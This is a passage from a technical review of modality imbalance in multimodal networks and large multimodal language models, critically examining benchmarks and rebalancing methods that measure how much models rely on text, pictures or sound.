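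Choosing the best weights separately for each example raised accuracy with all three inputs from 79.9% to 88.6%. The team interprets this gain as the accuracy lost by using fixed weights, but the weights for each example were chosen using the correct answer. If text is right 80% of the time on a two-class task and the other input is a coin toss, choosing between them after seeing the answer gives 90% accuracy, even though the coin toss contains no information. A method without access to the answers might therefore recover little of the 8.7-point gain.

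### Does higher accuracy mean more even reliance?

The probe-guided team trained networks on CREMA-D, then froze the encoders and fitted new classifiers to each one. The table compares the new classifiers' scores with the whole network's accuracy, in percent. MMPareto and InfoReg are two other rebalancing methods.

| Method | Sound features | Video features | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 58.7 | 46.1 | 61.6 |
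| Boost alone | 57.3 | 44.6 | 62.7 |
| AGM | 55.3 | 17.7 | 57.4 |
| MMPareto | 60.0 | 52.6 | 65.5 |
| OGM-GE | 58.0 | 51.7 | 69.1 |
| InfoReg | 60.8 | 58.0 | 67.7 |
| Boost with OGM-GE | 57.9 | 55.5 | 71.5 |

Better video features usually came with higher overall accuracy, with some exceptions. InfoReg had better features for both inputs than the boost with OGM-GE, but its overall accuracy was almost 4 points lower. The boost alone slightly raised accuracy, although both sets of features got slightly worse. Good video features also don't prove that a network relies on the video, since the rest of the network may give them little weight. Shuffling each input in the trained networks would test reliance more directly.

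Xu and colleagues used a common protocol to compare accuracy with a measure of balance across 17 methods and seven datasets. They conclude that greater balance doesn't guarantee better performance, and that no method offers a satisfactory trade-off between accuracy and computation.

Their measure of imbalance is the difference between the inputs' Shapley values. With two inputs, most of the terms cancel, and the difference is the network's accuracy with the first input alone minus its accuracy with the second alone. It can therefore be zero both for a network that solves XOR perfectly and for one that ignores both inputs.

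### Should the inputs count equally?

Suppose the best possible accuracy is 90% from text alone and 60% from pictures alone. A network that uses each input as well as possible has an imbalance of 0.3 on this measure. Its accuracy from pictures can't rise any further, so the imbalance can only reach zero if the network gets worse at using text.

In experiments by Shen and colleagues on Kinetics-Sounds, OGM-GE raised the video branch's accuracy from 30.4% to 34.6% but lowered the sound branch's from 58.6% to 55.8%. AIM raised video to 37.3% and sound to 63.2%, compared with 37.8% and 60.4% for networks trained on one input. The gap between the branches was wider with AIM than with OGM-GE (26 points compared with 21), but AIM's overall accuracy was 5 points higher.

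Li and colleagues also argue against making equal reliance on both inputs the goal. They report that AGM improves accuracy by encouraging a network to rely on the more informative input. However, AGM did badly in the probe-guided team's experiments, which used a different encoder from the original AGM experiments.

A better target is for each encoder to learn at least as much as it would alone. Training a separate model on each input measures how much that is, and helps distinguish a neglected input from an uninformative one. The video in CREMA-D was neglected, since its features improved by 9 points with the combined method. On CMU-MOSI, a classifier trained on the sound features scored 49% on a two-class task, and boosting the sound encoder left the score at 49%. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* acknowledges that its method can't tell neglected inputs from uninformative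 ones during training and would boost an input that was pure noise.

This target doesn't suit tasks like XOR, where the test is whether the whole network clearly beats the one-input ceiling.

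## Do large multimodal language models also rely on one input?

A multimodal language model answers in words when asked about pictures, video or sound. Developers usually train a language model on text first and attach encoders for the other inputs later. The training that follows typically pairs pictures or sounds with matching text, according to *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). VideoLLaMA2, for example, adds a visual encoder and an audio encoder to an existing language model, which then processes their output alongside the words of the question.

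This gives text a long head start. In the small-transformer experiments, the network came to depend most on the input it trained on first, so large multimodal models might favour text. The studies below can show which input a large model relies on, but not whether training order is the reason, because none of them changes that order.

A multiple-choice question turns a language model into a classifier, with the options as its classes. Researchers can then remove, damage or replace an input and see whether the answer changes. Ordinary benchmark scores don't show whether a model uses both inputs, since models could get much of their score from one input on most of the 23 benchmarks that Madaan and colleagues analysed. Removing the text is less clear-cut than removing a picture. The question and options are also text, so researchers can only remove a separate piece of written evidence.

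### Replacing one of three matching inputs

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) starts with inputs that are all about the same thing, such as a video of a dog, a recording of barking and a written scene about a dog, and then replaces one, two or all three with material about something else. The 255 questions require a model to recognise the subject and know a fact about it. Each question has four possible answers and an option to abstain.

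They tested Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6, VideoLLaMA2, Phi-4, Uni-MoE-2 and VITA-1.5. GPT-4o-mini received a written description of the sound instead of the recording. The table gives average accuracy on the half of the benchmark that uses AI-generated video and sound. Results on real recordings were similar.

| Inputs replaced | Average accuracy (%) |
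|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| Sound | 89.3 |
| Video | 83.9 |
| Text | 70.5 |
| Video and sound | 79.6 |
| Sound and text | 68.7 |
| Video and text | 36.4 |
| All three | 52.6 |

Replacing the text lowered the score by 19.5 points, replacing the video by 6.1, and replacing the sound by less than one. When only the text was wrong, the video and sound still agreed on the right answer, so the text often either outweighed both or led the model to abstain.

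People recognised the subject about equally well from each input, at 93% to 95%. Models may recognise it more reliably from text, such as a written scene about a dog, because language models handle text best. The benchmark therefore shows that text has the most influence, but not how much of that influence arises because models recognise the other inputs less reliably.

Al Nazi and colleagues also report that sound has a negative Shapley value in seven of the ten models, meaning that it lowers accuracy on average over all combinations of intact inputs. They conclude that sound is actively harmful in most models. But the negative values come from one comparison. When all three inputs are wrong, abstaining is nearly always correct, and the models score 52.6%. When the original sound is restored, the answer about the dog becomes correct, and they score 36.4%. The 16-point drop is therefore between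 two conditions with different correct answers.

In the other three comparisons, intact sound raises average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.3 points. If the baseline were instead how often a model gives the dog answer when no input shows a dog, which should be at most a quarter of the time, sound's average value would be positive. Sound adds little when the video and text are intact, but it may still be usable, like input B in the model with two copies of the answer.

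The answer options also affect the results. When the sound is a dog, the video a clock and the text a guitar, "dog" is probably the correct answer only because the options seldom include "clock" or "guitar". Without options, the two Qwen3-Omni models scored 3% to 9% when two inputs were wrong, and they scored lowest when only the text was intact. Replacing the text alone still lowered their scores by about 20 points, far more than replacing the sound alone did.

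### Damaged and missing inputs

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, damaged inputs instead of replacing them. They dropped or shuffled words, added noise or blur to pictures, and cut or silenced parts of recordings. They also tested with an input missing altogether. Their 273 questions come from three existing benchmarks.

The 14 models were six versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, Qwen3-Omni-30B, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5, OmniVinci-9B, OLA-7B and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of them and the average for all 14.

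| Available inputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.2 | 68.4 | 73.8 |
| All except sound | 78.5 | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| All except pictures | 71.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| All except text | 63.2 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| Text only | 40.8 | 47.8 | 41.0 |
| Question and options only | 34.5 | 30.7 | 32.5 |

The models scored between 34% and 48% with text alone and between 64% and 84% with all inputs, so they clearly used the pictures or the sound. Removing text again lowered scores the most on average, but the difference between removing text and removing pictures was much smaller than in the previous benchmark, and three models' scores fell slightly more without pictures.

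The paper is not entirely clear about what counts as text. It describes text as evidence separate from the question, but an illustrated example lists the question and options as the text. If the damage affected the question, some of the loss came from models not having an intact question to answer.

Kang and colleagues report that every model scored lower with damaged pictures than with no pictures, and lower with damaged sound than with no sound. The differences are small, at most 3.8 points, and those for pictures don't fit the paper's own detailed scores, in which Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 58.1% without pictures but at least 70.4% with every kind of heavy picture damage.

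Some models did score lower with a damaged input than with that input missing. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.8% with very noisy pictures and 72.0% with none, a difference of about 11 questions. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 65.6% when most of the sound was cut and 70.0% when there was none. The second comparison is weaker because annotators had discarded almost half of the heavily cut recordings as impossible to interpret, so the two scores cover different questions. A damaged input can probably lower some models' accuracy more than a missing one, but the evidence doesn't show that this is true of models in general.

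Oddly, when the pictures were very noisy, all 14 models did slightly better if the text was missing more words. The models may rely less on text that is obviously broken. Kang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it.

### A church bell that barks

*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* introduces MMA-Bench to test whether models follow the picture or the sound when the two disagree. The benchmark uses 658 video clips in which the source of the sound is visible, such as a ringing church bell. A second version of each clip has the sound from another clip, such as a dog barking. A model has to say what each clip shows and, separately, what sound it contains.

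The table gives accuracies in percent. In the "conflict" columns, the picture and sound don't match.

| Model | Picture question, matching | Picture question, conflict | Sound question, matching | Sound question, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7 | 91.9 | 57.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 94.1 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
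| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |
| ChatBridge | 51.6 | 54.7 | 41.6 | 7.1 |
| PandaGPT | 28.8 | 29.8 | 13.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fine-tuned | 94.7 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 79.8 |

In the Gemini models, a conflicting picture greatly reduced accuracy on questions about the sound, but a conflicting sound hardly affected answers about the picture. When the sound and picture match, a model can answer the sound question from the picture, so scores on those clips overstate how well it uses sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score on the sound question rose from 46.6% to 54.4% when silence replaced the sound.

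A false caption lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy more than a false sound did. Adding a caption such as "Vehicle" to a clip without a vehicle lowered the model's accuracy from 76.7% to 37.8% on the question about the picture and from 46.6% to 12.0% on the question about the sound.

The team also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at a given step, in two models. Text received 81% of the attention in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 56% in VideoLLaMA2. This is weak evidence of reliance on text, because the text includes the instructions, the question and the options, which a model needs even if it takes all its evidence from the clip.

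The changes in attention are more informative. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B attended more to the picture when the question was about the picture and more to the sound when it was about the sound. This shift was larger when the picture and sound conflicted, and largest in the later layers. So the model did respond to which input the question was about, but not strongly enough to answer correctly.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 13,277 clips, most of them with mismatched sound, raised its accuracy on questions about sound from 25.2% to 79.8% when the sound and picture conflicted. The training rewarded answers that matched the input being asked about. Like the paired pictures in VQA v2, the mismatched clips prevent a model from learning the right answers from one input alone.

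After fine-tuning, the model also answered less often from the wrong input. Its accuracy on the sound question with silent clips fell from 54.4% to 16.2%, an improvement because there was no sound to identify. False captions remained a problem. When given one, the model scored 91.9% on the picture question but only 28.6% on the sound question.

### One confident mistake

An input can cause an error without being dominant in general. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "modality sabotage" for cases where a confident error from one input overrides the other evidence. In the earlier example, a confident sound model outweighs a less certain video model. If the video model was right, this is modality sabotage, even if sound is usually more reliable.

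To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues get a separate prediction and a short self-assessment from each input, then combine them with a simple rule. They can then list which inputs supported the right answer and which pushed the result toward a wrong one. When they applied this to emotion recognition, they found systematic differences in how reliable the inputs were.

The method explains errors that arise when it combines separate predictions. A model that receives all the inputs at once may combine them differently, so a different input may cause its errors.

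Confidence is also a poor guide to which input a model should trust. In tests by Al Nazi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 averaged 98.5% confidence when two inputs were wrong, but its accuracy was 70.5%.

### When removing text helps

Text isn't always the most useful input. *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on whether two online shop listings are for the same product. The models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and four sizes of Qwen3.5. They are the newest models in any of these studies, though several already have successors.

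For three of the benchmark's 14 tasks, the team removed either the pictures or the product titles. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Task | Questions | Everything | No pictures | No titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List a product's attributes | 104 | 63.6 | 48.8 | 40.6 |
| Find a conflict between two listings | 41 | 58.5 | 49.8 | 61.2 |
| Decide which rule, if any, shows that the products differ | 139 | 61.2 | 43.7 | 69.4 |

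Removing the pictures lowered scores on all three tasks. Removing the titles lowered scores even more on the first task but raised them on the other two. The 2.7-point gain on the second task is only about one question per model, so the third task matters more. All ten models did better on it without titles.

This shows that models can depend heavily on pictures, but not that they ignored the titles. When the products were the same, so that no rule applied, removing the titles raised accuracy from 48.3% to 71.7%. Different wording in the titles had apparently led the models to report differences that didn't exist. When the correct answer was that the titles referred to different products, removing them lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 13.3%.

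The average gain of 8.2 points therefore combines large effects in opposite directions. If the benchmark had contained fewer pairs of identical products, removing the titles could have lowered the average instead. You et al. built the benchmark from pairs that two earlier systems had misjudged, so misleading titles may be more common in it than in ordinary listings.

A drop in accuracy measures whether an input helps on balance, but a model also relies on an input when that input misleads it. Counting those cases too, the titles strongly influenced these models, though the pictures still mattered.

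*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave 13 models the same evidence either as text or as a picture of that text. The paper reports that reliance shifts between the two forms and that the mechanism still needs a fuller explanation.

### Recognising the evidence and using it

A model may neglect an input because it can't recognise the contents (a perception failure) or because it recognises them but fails to combine them with its other inputs (an integration failure). Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two with short logic problems. A model gets a fact, such as "Bob is curious", and a rule, such as "Curious people are purple", and has to choose the conclusion that follows. The facts come as written sentences, clear synthetic speech or simple labelled diagrams, while the rules are always written.

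They tested Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal on 1,000 problems per condition. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Facts in the problem | All in diagrams | All in speech | All in text | Spread across the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One useful fact and some distractors | 65.3 | 74.7 | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Three facts, all needed | 73.2 | 82.4 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

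In the first row, the average of the three single-input scores is 78.2%, so spreading the facts lowered the score by about 8 points. The loss is much larger in the second row, where three of the models scored between 30% and 50% when they had to combine a fact from each input, far below their scores with any single input. Phi-4 Multimodal scored 79.1%, almost the same as with diagrams alone, so this failure isn't universal either.

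When the three inputs supported different answers, the models preferred different inputs. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 followed the diagram in 49% of cases, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the speech in 45%, and the other two followed the text in 49% and 46%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did badly on the sounds in MMA-Bench, so its preference for speech here suggests that "audio" is too broad a category, since a spoken sentence is much closer to text than a dog's bark is.

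To find where the models failed, Wang and colleagues took the problems with one useful fact and prompted each model twice, first to list the facts in all the inputs and then to reason from them. The three models they tested recognised the facts almost perfectly, and splitting the task this way substantially improved their answers. They conclude that the main barrier is integrating information from the inputs rather than perceiving it.

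The result shows that poor perception can't explain these errors. But listing the facts also turns the diagrams and speech into text, which these models reason with best. The models could therefore improve because they no longer have to reason over pictures and sounds, even if they have no special difficulty combining inputs. The low score for diagrams alone supports this explanation, because all the facts in that condition come from one input. The problems that require three facts are better evidence of a separate difficulty in combining inputs, at least for three of the four models.

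The team also tried to directly correct how Qwen2.5-Omni-7B integrates its inputs. Spreading attention more evenly in the first four layers improved its answers, while the same change in later layers had little effect. This suggests that part of the problem arises early, although in MMA-Bench the model's attention to the input named in a question changed most in the later layers.

Failure to recognise the input matters more with natural recordings. In MMA-Bench, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B identified only 33.7% of the sounds when the video was blacked out, not much more than the 25.2% it identified when the picture conflicted with the sound. The black frames may have confused it, but they showed no object that could compete with the sound. Much of its poor performance on conflicting clips was therefore not caused by the picture overriding a sound it had recognised. Fine-tuning raised the score with black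 frames to 82.5%, so the recordings contained enough information to identify most of the sounds.

The product benchmark also suggests that some models have trouble comparing pictures, which better integration of text and pictures would not fix. One of its tasks asks for the visual difference between two products and provides pictures but no titles, so titles can't have distracted the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 81.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 80.3%, but Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and Kimi K3 38.0%.
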